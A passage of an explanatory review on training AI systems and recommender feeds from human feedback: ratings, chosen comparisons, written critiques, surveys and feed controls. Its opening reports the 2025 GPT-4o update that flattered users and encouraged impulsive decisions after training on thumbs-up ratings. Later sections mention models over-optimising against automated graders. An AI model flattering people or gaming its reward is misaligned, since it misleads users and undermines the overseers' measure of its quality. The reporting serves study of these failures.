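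On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company found that the ratings were often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers.

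OpenAI's tests before release also missed the problem. None of them checked for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up on advice can arrive too early to be informative. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can rate the answer within seconds, long before they know whether the advice was good.

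### Choosing which comparisons to request

Since each label carries so little information, developers have tried to collect only the most useful ones. Asghari and colleagues have the language model write 16 answers to each prompt. A set of 100 small networks then predicts which answer would win in each possible pair, and the system requests a label for the pair on which their predictions vary most. For a question about the sentiment of a text, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

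With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system did as well as conventional training did with 200,000. The choice of pairs accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction, because collecting comparisons on the model's latest answers also helped. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. All the labels came from a larger AI model trained on human choices, which was used in place of human raters.

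Melikidze and colleagues kept the prompts the same and varied only how they chose the pairs, from answers by 30 different language models. An AI judge again replaced human raters. They used the resulting comparisons both to fine-tune a language model and to train a reward model, and measured the gain in benchmark score over the starting model:

| How they chose each pair | Gain for the language model, in points | Gain for the reward model, in points |
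|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair whose winner was most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large model's answer over a small one's, with no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons between pairs with a large gap in quality gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which required about 40,000 comparisons to match the full set without active selection.

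The last row is the most surprising, because the best fine-tuning result used no judgements. A comparison gives the language model two texts to learn from as well as a verdict, and here the texts seem to have mattered more. The most uncertain pairs helped fine-tuning less than random pairs did, even though they should yield the most bits per label. But the method without labels did worst at predicting judgements, a task closer to learning what people want.

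Oh and colleagues found no consistent advantage in choosing pairs over selecting them at random. Their method picked prompts on which the language model was uncertain, then pairs with a large estimated gap in quality. Its win rate was no higher than that of random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. It prevented some collapses in one small model but helped stronger models much less. One likely reason their result differs from that of Melikidze and colleagues is that they drew every answer from the model they were training. Melikidze and colleagues could choose from 30 models of very different ability, which gave careful selection more room to help. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection method.

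Real raters could change these results in either direction. People agree more often when one answer is clearly better, so pairs with a large gap should give cleaner labels. But people also differ in reliability, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of whom to ask as part of the same problem. Methods that look for disagreement between predictions can also miss errors that the predictions share. If all 100 networks have learned that people like flattery, they will agree that the flattering answer wins, and the system will be unlikely to ask anyone about it.

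## Written critiques after the task

If an owner rates a robot four out of ten for carrying a cup, the score doesn't show whether the owner disliked the cup's height, its speed or the drips on the rug. The robot has less to work out if the owner writes, "In the second half you carried the cup too far from the table. Bring it down to about ten centimetres." From this critique, the robot can learn when it went wrong, which standard it failed to meet and how it could correct the fault.

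People often leave out part of a critique. "Something went wrong near the end" locates the problem but doesn't give the standard for judging it. If someone writes "Lower the arm by 20 centimetres" without giving a reason, the correction may not suit a different table.

### What each part is worth

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares the parts on a puzzle in which a solver has to find a hidden sequence of $L$ steps, with $S$ options at each step, and gets feedback after every attempt. Its measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which the earlier feedback never determines what the next attempt will score. The last column below applies the puzzle to a carry of ten steps with four options each, and gives the most attempts a careful solver could need.

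| Feedback after each attempt | How the difficulty grows | Attempts for the ten-step carry |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step was right | $S^L$ | 1,048,576 |
| Which step was the first wrong one | $S \times L$ | 31 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | $L$ | 11 |
| The whole correct sequence | Constant | 2 |

Locating the fault makes by far the largest difference. The huge number in the first row applies to pass-or-fail feedback, not to scores in general. If the owner gave a mark for each correct step, the solver could change one step at a time and finish within 22 attempts without any explanation.

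The results also depend on strong assumptions. The solver must have access to the rewards each possible goal would give and be able to detect when a critique contradicts one of those goals. The critiques may contain random errors but no consistent bias, and the true goal must be among those the solver considers. Xu and colleagues prove that if critiques also distinguish between the possible goals at least as well as rewards would, learning from critiques is no harder, by their measure, than learning from rewards.

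Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis about the goal that remains consistent with the critiques so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it tries the action that scores highest under the most optimistic hypothesis. After $T$ attempts, its total shortfall from the best possible reward grows no faster than about

$$T^{3/4}\sqrt{d}$$

where $d$ is the difficulty measure, leaving out terms that depend on the number of hypotheses. For a fixed $d$, sixteen times as many attempts halve the limit on the average shortfall.

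Xu and colleagues used a language model to approximate these steps in Battleship and Minesweeper. This method did better than having the same model reason its way to one move at a time. They concede that their measure can exaggerate a problem's difficulty. It is infinite for some problems that are trivial in practice because the critique names the best action.

### Revising the work and imitating the revision

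A language model can use a critique immediately by rewriting its answer, but the improvement is lost when the conversation ends. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, preserved the improvement through training. A person criticised a summary of a post, a model wrote five revisions, and the same model picked the one that best incorporated the criticism. The researchers then trained a model to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

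For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, annotators wrote a critique of one summary's most important shortcoming, compared two other summaries, and wrote an ideal summary themselves. Training a model on summaries revised using the critiques worked at least as well as training it on the annotators' own summaries. The best system used both critiques and comparisons. A model trained on the revised summaries wrote 64 summaries of a post, and a reward model trained on the comparisons chose one. Judges preferred the chosen summary to a human-written one 50.8% of the time.

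The step that picks a revision was weak. The revision it chose beat a random one 56% of the time, but the longest revision did so 65% of the time, so the judges may have been rewarding length.

Training uses only the demonstration that the model wrote under the critique's guidance, not the critique itself. As usual with imitation, the model also learns any changes in the demonstration that nobody asked for.

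### Carrying the lesson into the first attempt

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, looked for better ways to make a model keep the benefit of critiques after it stops receiving them. In their set-up, a model answers a prompt $x$ with $y_0$, receives a critique $c$ and writes a second answer, $y_1$. In the final test, it gets no critique and is scored only on its first answer.

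The obvious approach is to reward both answers with ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_0) + R(x, y_1)\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward. But the model writes $y_1$ with the critique in front of it, so training mostly teaches it to respond well to critiques. A robot could similarly learn to obey "lower" perfectly and still start every carry too high.

Song and colleagues' first method, self-distillation, trains the model to give its second answer when it sees only the original prompt. For a group of $N$ attempts at one prompt, training increases

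$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \log \pi(y_1^i \mid x), \qquad A_i = R(x, y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_0^j)$$

Here $\pi(y_1^i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model would write the $i$-th second answer without seeing the critique. The weight $A_i$ is that answer's reward minus the average reward of the first answers.

Subtracting the average of the first answers lets the model keep learning when the critiques work well. Suppose two of eight first answers are right and the critiques help the model get all eight second answers right. Each second answer then has a weight of 0.75. The more usual choice, subtracting the average of the second answers, would give each one a weight of zero, so the model would learn nothing from them. If each second answer has a 95% chance of being right, all eight would be right 66% of the time.

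The formula is slightly biased, because the model wrote the second answers with a critique in view but is learning to answer without one. The standard correction weights each answer by multiplying together a ratio for every word: its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. If each word of a 500-word answer is 2% less likely without the critique, the answer's weight shrinks to 0.00004 of what it was. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and gave better final results without the correction.

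Their second method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer. It adds the loss

$$-\lambda \log \pi(c \mid x, y_0)$$

to ordinary training on both attempts, where $\lambda$ sets its weight. Predicting a complaint is not the same as fixing the fault, but every failed answer now provides a whole text to learn from, which matters most when the model rarely succeeds.

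The table gives results for the first answer. The learner was a model with 8 billion parameters. In Knights and Knaves, the solver works out who is lying. LitBench scores stories on a ten-point scale.

| Test | Before training | Rewards, one attempt | Rewards, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
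| Binary Matrix (a puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (a puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, after training on DAPO | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Adding a critique and a second attempt to ordinary training usually made little difference to the first answer. It made a large difference on Binary Matrix, so Song and colleagues' explanation doesn't hold for every task. Their own methods did best on all six tests, but their lead was much smaller in mathematics, where the practice problems differed more from the test problems.

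To test whether the details in the critiques mattered, researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both tests. However, the critiques came from a language model much larger than the one being trained, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model's additional knowledge.

### When the critique gives away the answer

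A model learns little from a second answer that it merely copied from the critique. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LANPO*, tested an extreme case of this by showing a model the correct answers to the problems it was training on. Its training scores rose quickly, but it did no better on new problems than a model trained on rewards alone. When they instead gave the model worked solutions to other problems, it often didn't use them.

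Li and colleagues therefore had the model criticise its earlier attempts without knowing whether they were right, and turned solutions to similar problems into general advice. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with self-criticism scored 38.2% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition at the first attempt, compared with 34.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning. It scored 42.3% when it could also revise its answer during the test.

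*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques when rewards give no direction. If all eight attempts at a prompt fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. The method then shows the model all the failures with their critiques, asks for new answers, and replaces one of the failures with a successful new answer. With one success in eight, the average reward is 0.125, so the successful answer gets a weight of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125.

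On one chatbot test, this method needed 80 training steps to match the final result of training on comparisons with a reference answer, making it 2.25 times as efficient. Averaged across several tests, it beat the best competing method by 9.3 points with one starting model but only 2.2 with a stronger one.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Developers can also use critiques to rewrite a model's instructions without changing its parameters. These edits are quick to undo, and anyone can read them. Feedback Descent, a method of this kind, scored 8.25 on LitBench in Song and colleagues' comparison, close to the scores of their own methods. On the three puzzles, it barely improved on the untrained model. Written advice can apparently change how a model tells a story without being able to teach it a skill it lacks.

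Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, also had mixed results when they tried prompt rewriting on two tasks, writing short stories and planning experiments in AI alignment research. It didn't improve the stories, but it improved the plans a quarter as much as direct training on an expert's scores could.

### Training a grader on the expert's reasons

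Ye and Benton were mainly interested in work that an expert can judge well but has no time to judge often. An automated grader, based on the same model as the AI writer, scores the writer's work during training. Periodically, the expert reviews fresh samples in detail, and the researchers use those reviews to update the grader before the writer exploits the grader's mistakes.

No human expert took part. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, stood in for one, which allowed the researchers to measure what unlimited expert attention would have achieved. They expressed each result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

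$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{R_{\text{method}} - R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{max}} - R_{\text{start}}}$$

$R$ is the expert's average score for the writer's work, and $R_{\text{max}}$ is the average the writer reached when the expert scored every training sample. That direct training raised the average by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans.

| How the grader learned | Stories: share recovered | Stories: saving in expert samples | Plans: share recovered | Plans: saving in expert samples |
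|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Critiques used to improve its prompt | Up to 35% | 50-fold | Up to 35% | 30-fold |
| Training on the full reviews, fewer samples | About 80% | Up to 20-fold | 100% | 10-fold |
| Training on the full reviews, more samples | 100% | 3-fold | 100% | Less than 10-fold |

Improving the grader's prompt took few resources but soon stopped helping. For the plans, it did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Training the grader's parameters on the expert's reasoning worked far better, but it needed thousands of reviews to start with, and at first it lowered the grader's agreement with the expert.

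In the most informative test, Ye and Benton left out the written critiques and trained a grader for the stories to predict only the expert's numerical score, using as many samples as in the most expensive version above. The writer over-optimised against this grader within 200 steps of every update.

They also showed the grader an expert's critique without its score, had it write its own assessment, and then trained it to produce that assessment without the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as training on an equal number of full reviews with scores. Experts who explain their judgements well may therefore not need to give scores.

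The grader trained on text wrote out its reasoning before it scored a story, while the grader trained on numbers gave a score directly. Some of the difference in their results may therefore come from reasoning first, regardless of who supplied the reasons. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

### Remarks about a robot's movements

Robots need some way to connect words with movements before they can learn from a critique. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, trained a model on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence such as "move higher" that described how the second differed from the first. The model represents a trajectory as a point $\phi$ and a sentence as an arrow $\psi$. Training adjusts both to raise

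$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\psi\cdot(\phi_B - \phi_A)}}$$

which is close to 1 when the arrow points from trajectory $A$ towards trajectory $B$.

Suppose the owner watches the robot carry something and types "keep it lower", and the robot has already learned an arrow for that remark. The robot adds the arrow to the point for that carry, which gives the point for an imaginary carry that is similar but lower. It then learns that the owner prefers the imaginary carry to the real one.

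The robot also infers something from what the owner didn't write. The owner could have typed "go slower" but mentioned height instead, so a lower carry is probably a bigger improvement than a slower one. This is the choice model again, with the possible remarks as the choice set. One remark can produce several comparisons this way, though some will be wrong if the owner never thought about speed.

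Ten people used the language method to teach a robot arm to pick up a spoon near a pan. They also taught it by choosing between pairs of trajectories, and gave 20 pieces of feedback each way. In a survey afterwards, they scored the language method 23.9% higher on average, and they rated the movements the robot learned from it more highly. Each remark took 11.3% less time than a comparison, even including typing, because people watched one movement instead of two. Still, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient.

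The robot had learned to connect words with only a few things, including its speed and its distance from the pan. It couldn't handle objects that weren't in its earlier training, remarks about several faults at once, or vague warnings such as "Be careful around that stove."

A critique can also guide a robot through every step of a task. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, labelled each action in a set of good and bad demonstrations with a text about the robot's progress, the quality of the action and how to adjust it. They trained a language model to produce these texts, then used it to teach the robot with the loss

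$$\max\big(0,\ \ell(c, a) - \ell(c, a^*)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the text for the expert's action $a^*$, $a$ is the robot's own action, and $\ell$ measures how badly a text fits an action according to the language model. The robot is penalized when the expert's critique would not fit its own action.

This improved on earlier methods in simulated driving, navigation and manipulation when added to ordinary imitation. The texts all came from fixed rules, which kept them consistent and easy to produce. Yang and colleagues' guarantee also requires different actions to receive distinguishable texts. If carrying an object high and carrying it low were both labelled "moving steadily towards the table", the loss could not teach the robot to prefer carrying it low.

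### Time, understanding and mistakes

Hirota and colleagues' timings show that a short remark need not take longer than a comparison, but a detailed review can. In Ye and Benton's experiment, direct training on the stories used about 150,000 expert scores. A 20-fold reduction would still leave 7,500 reviews, which would take a human expert 1,250 hours at ten minutes each. Scheurer and colleagues' much shorter critiques, together with the other annotations and the evaluations, cost $40,000.

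Time spent writing critiques is wasted if the system cannot understand them. Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. A GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters did this exactly in 38.5% of cases, and one with 6.7 billion did so in 8.2%. Newer models are far better at following instructions, but *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models still often struggle to learn from corrections during a conversation.

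Cook and colleagues treated using feedback as a skill that a model can practise. A student model tried to solve problems while talking to a teacher model that had extra information, such as the answer. The student earned a reward only if it reached a correct solution. Practice on mathematics made the student better at using feedback on programming, and vice versa. It also became less likely to answer too early when a problem left out something important.

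In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that training a model on critiques can teach it to accept them indiscriminately, including bad ones. Having the model criticise itself does not solve this problem, because it tends to miss the mistakes it is prone to make.

A learner that permanently rules out every goal a critique contradicts can rule out the true goal because of a single wrong critique. If one critique in ten is wrong, and each wrong critique contradicts the true goal, the learner has only a 35% chance of still considering that goal after ten critiques. HELiX avoids this by averaging over many critiques. As with ratings, averaging removes random errors but not a bias that all the critics share.

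Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much of a critique they keep, from methods that train on the full text to those that reduce it to one number. A single number is convenient because standard reinforcement learning can use it directly. But if an owner writes that the robot carried an object very steadily but far too high, and the system records only five out of ten, the robot may become less steady while correcting the height.

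## Clicks, surveys and written requests in recommender systems

Most people who use a recommender system aren't trying to teach it anything. Suppose the robot's owner scrolls through short videos while waiting for the coffee. Whenever they finish, skip or like a video, the system gets a signal it can use to choose the next one.

### How a feed ranks items

A feed first narrows its stock of videos or posts to a shortlist, then gives each item on the list a score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write the score of item $i$ for user $u$ as

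$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i)$$

Each $f_k$ is usually the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a like or a comment, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives it. Platforms typically choose the weights through A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of the feed.

With invented numbers, the owner's next two candidates might look like this:

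| Predicted reaction | Weight | Baking lesson | Heated argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching to the end | 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Liking | 3 | 10% | 5% |
| Commenting | 10 | 1% | 6% |
| Score | | 0.80 | 1.35 |

The argument comes first mainly because the owner is more likely to comment on it. The calculation doesn't include whether they would be glad to have watched it.

The industry calls such reactions engagement, and ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on published and leaked company research and a workshop with outside researchers and staff from seven large platforms. They report that when some users got a mostly chronological feed for three months in 2020, their time on the site fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Losing engagement ranking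 may explain only part of the drop, because the usual feeds also rank posts by things like quality.

### Fewer than 100 answers per million views

Every view produces some engagement data, even if it is only the number of seconds before the viewer swiped away. Surveys produce far less. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a short-video platform where researchers at the Chinese company Kuaishou tested their method. A questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. A million views therefore yield about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers.

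The questionnaire asks whether the viewer is satisfied with the video and offers three replies: satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Each reply carries at most 1.6 bits, so a million views yield less than 160 bits. Recording whether each viewer finished the video could yield up to a million bits, though many of them might have little to do with what the viewer wants.

Survey answers can arrive quickly, since the question appears once someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, and one tap answers it. A survey differs from a click mainly because the person has to stop and judge. The platform can also choose at random whom to ask, whereas a small minority of users often produce most of the likes and comments, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

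Because survey answers are so few, platforms train a model to predict the missing ones, much as language model developers do with a reward model. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok estimates the answer any user would give about any video from what it knows about both. TikTok then adds these estimates to the weighted sum, alongside likes and comments. Suppose the model estimates a 10% chance that the owner will dislike the baking lesson and a 40% chance that they will dislike the argument. If dislike has a weight of −2, the baking lesson's score becomes 0.60 and the argument's becomes 0.55, so the baking lesson moves to the top.

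People who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them. Suppose TikTok surveys 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant ones about a video, and 100 of the keen users and 10 of the reluctant ones answer. If 20 of those keen users and 5 of those reluctant ones dislike the video, the raw share is 25 out of 110, or 23%. Yu and colleagues predict each person's chance of answering and divide the weight of their answer by it. Each keen user's answer then counts 10 times and each reluctant user's 100 times, which gives 700 out of 2,000, or 35%. This is right if the reluctant users who answered are typical of those who didn't, but with only ten of them it could easily be wrong.

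The predictions can be weak. One platform in Cunningham and colleagues' review reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation.

A hundred survey answers barely change a model that also learns from a million views. Li and colleagues address this by giving the answers their own small set of parameters. The main ranking model can use what those parameters have learned, but training on clicks and watch time can't overwrite them. Another training term, adapted from DPO, pushes the main model to rank videos people found satisfying above those they didn't.

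A seven-day test of the system covered about 5% of traffic, in two parts of the platform. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. At TikTok, the survey model reduced dislikes by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.8%. These changes are small, but they affect a great many people.

Watch time also rose by about half a percent in Li and colleagues' test. They interpret this as a sign of lasting value to users, but a week of watch time can't establish that.

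### What session data cannot show

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that platforms make a mistake whenever they treat behaviour as proof of preference. A platform can make this mistake even if its only aim is to please its users. Similarly, a party host who sees a guest eat nearly a whole bowl of crisps could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

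In their model, a user consists of an impulsive self and a considered self, and the considered self's preferences count as what the user really wants. The user sees one item after another. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average while the considered self is still interested, and after each item that interest continues with probability $q$. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing, but the user may not leave, because after each item the impulsive self continues to the next with probability $p$. The time spent on an item could have been worth $W$ elsewhere.

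The average number of items in a session is

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the user's average net benefit is

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first fraction covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the extra ones. If the net benefit would be negative, the considered self doesn't open the app.

Take two users for whom $\bar v$ is 4 and $W$ is 1:

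| | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Items wanted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented user | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Hooked user | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The two users' session lengths have the same distribution, not just the same average. The length of a session depends on two independent waiting times, one set by $q$ and the other by $p$, and swapping $q$ and $p$ leaves the probability of every length unchanged. However many sessions a platform recorded from each user, it could not tell from their lengths which user was hooked.

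Trying to increase engagement can then do harm without anyone noticing. Suppose $q$ stays at 0.8 and the platform starts with content that has no impulsive pull. The user views 5 items and gains 15. If the platform makes its content harder to put down, raising $p$ to 0.9, sessions grow to 14 items but the benefit drops to 6. At a $p$ of 15/16, engagement peaks at 20 items and the user gains nothing. If $p$ goes any higher, the user quits altogether, so the platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

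Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that gripping content is always bad. If content becomes more valuable as it becomes harder to put down, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while. If nothing on the platform has much impulsive pull and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best policy. But it is hard to find out which case applies.

Even a few survey answers could help tell the two users apart. In the model, the contented user's net benefit from a ten-item session averages about 24, and the hooked user's about 0.3. For a twenty-item session, the figures are 53 and −9. Asking how long people had meant to stay would also separate the users, since one wanted five items and the other wanted two. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check whether engagement is a good guide for some kind of content, and relying on the plentiful behavioural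 data where it is. This takes far fewer answers than training a model to predict everyone's satisfaction.

The suggestion depends on getting people's considered judgments. A question that appears seven seconds into a video may reach someone who is enjoying an argument they will later regret. Li and colleagues checked their questionnaire by confirming that satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual, which suggests that the answers weren't random. But this check can't establish whether the questionnaire detects regret, because people may also engage more with videos they later regret.

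The model also leaves out much of what platforms record. Whether someone opens the app the next day is behaviour too, and in the model the considered self makes that decision. Return visits are therefore a better guide to what people want than session length, but the platform has to wait longer to observe them.

### How far ahead a user has to plan

People who know that a system learns from their behaviour can change that behaviour to steer it. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, many of whom did this. They might click on a post just to get more like it, or skip one quickly to get fewer. A system designed to treat each click and skip as a spontaneous reaction has the wrong choice set for these users, because they are choosing between future feeds as well as between videos.

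In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when such steering is worth the user's effort. One example is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The platform favors the singer because those sessions last longer. To change this, the listener has to turn down songs they would partly enjoy and wait for the recommendations to improve.

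In the hardest case, other listeners' behaviour makes the singer the platform's default. Turning the songs down then pays off only if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

Here $r_b$ is the listener's reward from the calm music and $r_a$ is the reward from the singer. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward at the next recommendation counts compared with the same reward now. The left side is roughly how many recommendations ahead the listener plans. If $r_b$ is 10 and $r_a$ is 8, the listener has to plan more than five recommendations ahead. If $r_a$ is 9 instead, the listener has to plan more than ten ahead, because there is less to gain from switching. A listener who plans less far ahead accepts the singer, and the platform learns nothing about the calm music.

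A button that registers dislike makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Let $c$ be the cost of the click and $\rho$ the length of a calm session divided by the length of a session with the singer. For a small enough $c$, the right side of the condition becomes

$$\frac{r_b - (\rho\, r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a}$$

The threshold falls from 5 to 3.5 when the rewards are 10 and 8, a click carries a penalty of 1, and calm sessions are half as long. The button helps because it lets the listener object to a song and still listen to some of it, when otherwise they could object only by refusing.

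Shirali assumes that people know exactly how much they will enjoy each option and that the platform knows how each type of user behaves. Real users know less, so the thresholds are better for comparing designs than for predicting what users will do.

### Testing YouTube's buttons

YouTube already has buttons of this kind. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested them in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, using 140 simulated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as the alt-right or the political left, for up to half an hour per video. This raised the topic's share of homepage recommendations to between 20% and 37%. Each account then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic, using the same method each time.

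The researchers also surveyed 300 American adults about the buttons. The table combines the two studies. Its usage column covers people who knew of the control and had received unwanted recommendations, and the ratings come from people who had tried the control.

| Control | Change in unwanted homepage videos | Knew of it | Had used it for this | Rated effectiveness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
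| "Not interested" | −88% | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Deleting videos from the watch history | −77% | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |
| Disliking videos already watched | −45% | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |

"Not interested" worked best, but 44% of people didn't know it existed. Nearly everyone knew of the dislike button, which was among the weaker options. People rated "Don't recommend channel" highest, perhaps because its effect is easy to see. It almost always removed the channels the account had blocked, but other channels on the same topic took their place.

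None of the controls significantly reduced unwanted recommendations beside a playing video, so someone who had cleared a topic from their homepage could still see it after opening a video.

The simulated accounts were also more consistent than people, because they pressed the same button whenever the topic appeared and never went back to watch another video about it. Real users in an earlier study described by Liu and colleagues generally considered YouTube's controls ineffective and said that getting results took sustained time and effort. Both findings could be right if real users keep watching some of what they have asked not to see. The audit had only five accounts for each combination of topic and strategy, and YouTube may have changed its system since 2022.

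### Who uses the controls, and what happens later

Few people use feed controls. Most platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop put the proportion at a few percent of users, not counting the follow button. The default setting strongly affects use. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the option on, whereas 35% kept them hidden when the option was already on. Someone who leaves a control alone may never have seen it, so the system learns very little from their inaction.

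Even sparse signals can be useful. Facebook used clicks on the X that hides a post to train a model to predict what people would dislike, and added those predictions to its ranking. Survey answers saying that posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%.

Platforms usually test a change for a week or two before they launch it, which may be too short to judge its value. Facebook removed most of its quality measures, such as penalties for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were slightly more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

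This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the considered self decides whether to return to a platform. But retention, or whether people keep using the platform, is a very slow signal and reveals little about which posts drove people away. It also depends on other influences, such as which platform their friends use.

The evidence that surveys improve retention is weaker. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models of survey answers was associated with higher long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Yu and colleagues have since reported that improving TikTok's survey model raised long-term retention by 0.01%.

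Even large changes to ranking typically shifted broader measures, such as well-being, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. To detect a difference of 0.05 reliably, a platform would need answers from about 6,300 people in each group. If only 2% of people answered, it would have to ask more than 300,000 in each.

### Turning a sentence into a ranking signal

Like a spoken correction to a robot, a written request such as "fewer arguments, more baking" can apply to everything that comes later. Carroll and colleagues designed CTRL-Rec, which they published in October 2025, to add such requests to an ordinary feed:

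$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \text{score}_{\text{base}}(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\, v(u,i,r)$$

The first term is the usual weighted sum. The second is the weight that the platform gives to requests, multiplied by $v$, an estimate of how satisfied user $u$ would be with item $i$ given the request $r$. If $v$ is 0.9 for the baking lesson and 0.1 for the argument, and the weight is 1, the scores from the first table become 1.70 and 1.45. The baking lesson ranks higher, although the owner's past behaviour still counts.

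A large language model could estimate $v$ by reading the request and judging each item, but no platform could afford to do that for millions of items every time somebody typed a sentence. Carroll and colleagues have the language model do the judging in advance, on a sample, and train a faster system to imitate it:

1. A language model looks at real people's film ratings and writes requests they might make. Some are as vague as wanting "something gentle", while others are as precise as 1990s horror without zombies.
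2. Another language model scores how well randomly chosen films fit each request. This produced 220,000 examples.
3. Two smaller models learn from the examples. One turns a user's request into a list of numbers, $f(u,r)$, and the other turns a film's description into a list of the same length, $g(i)$. Training adjusts both so that multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, $f(u,r)^\top g(i)$, comes close to the language model's score.
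4. The system works out the list for every film ahead of time. When a request arrives, it computes one new list and compares it with all the stored ones.

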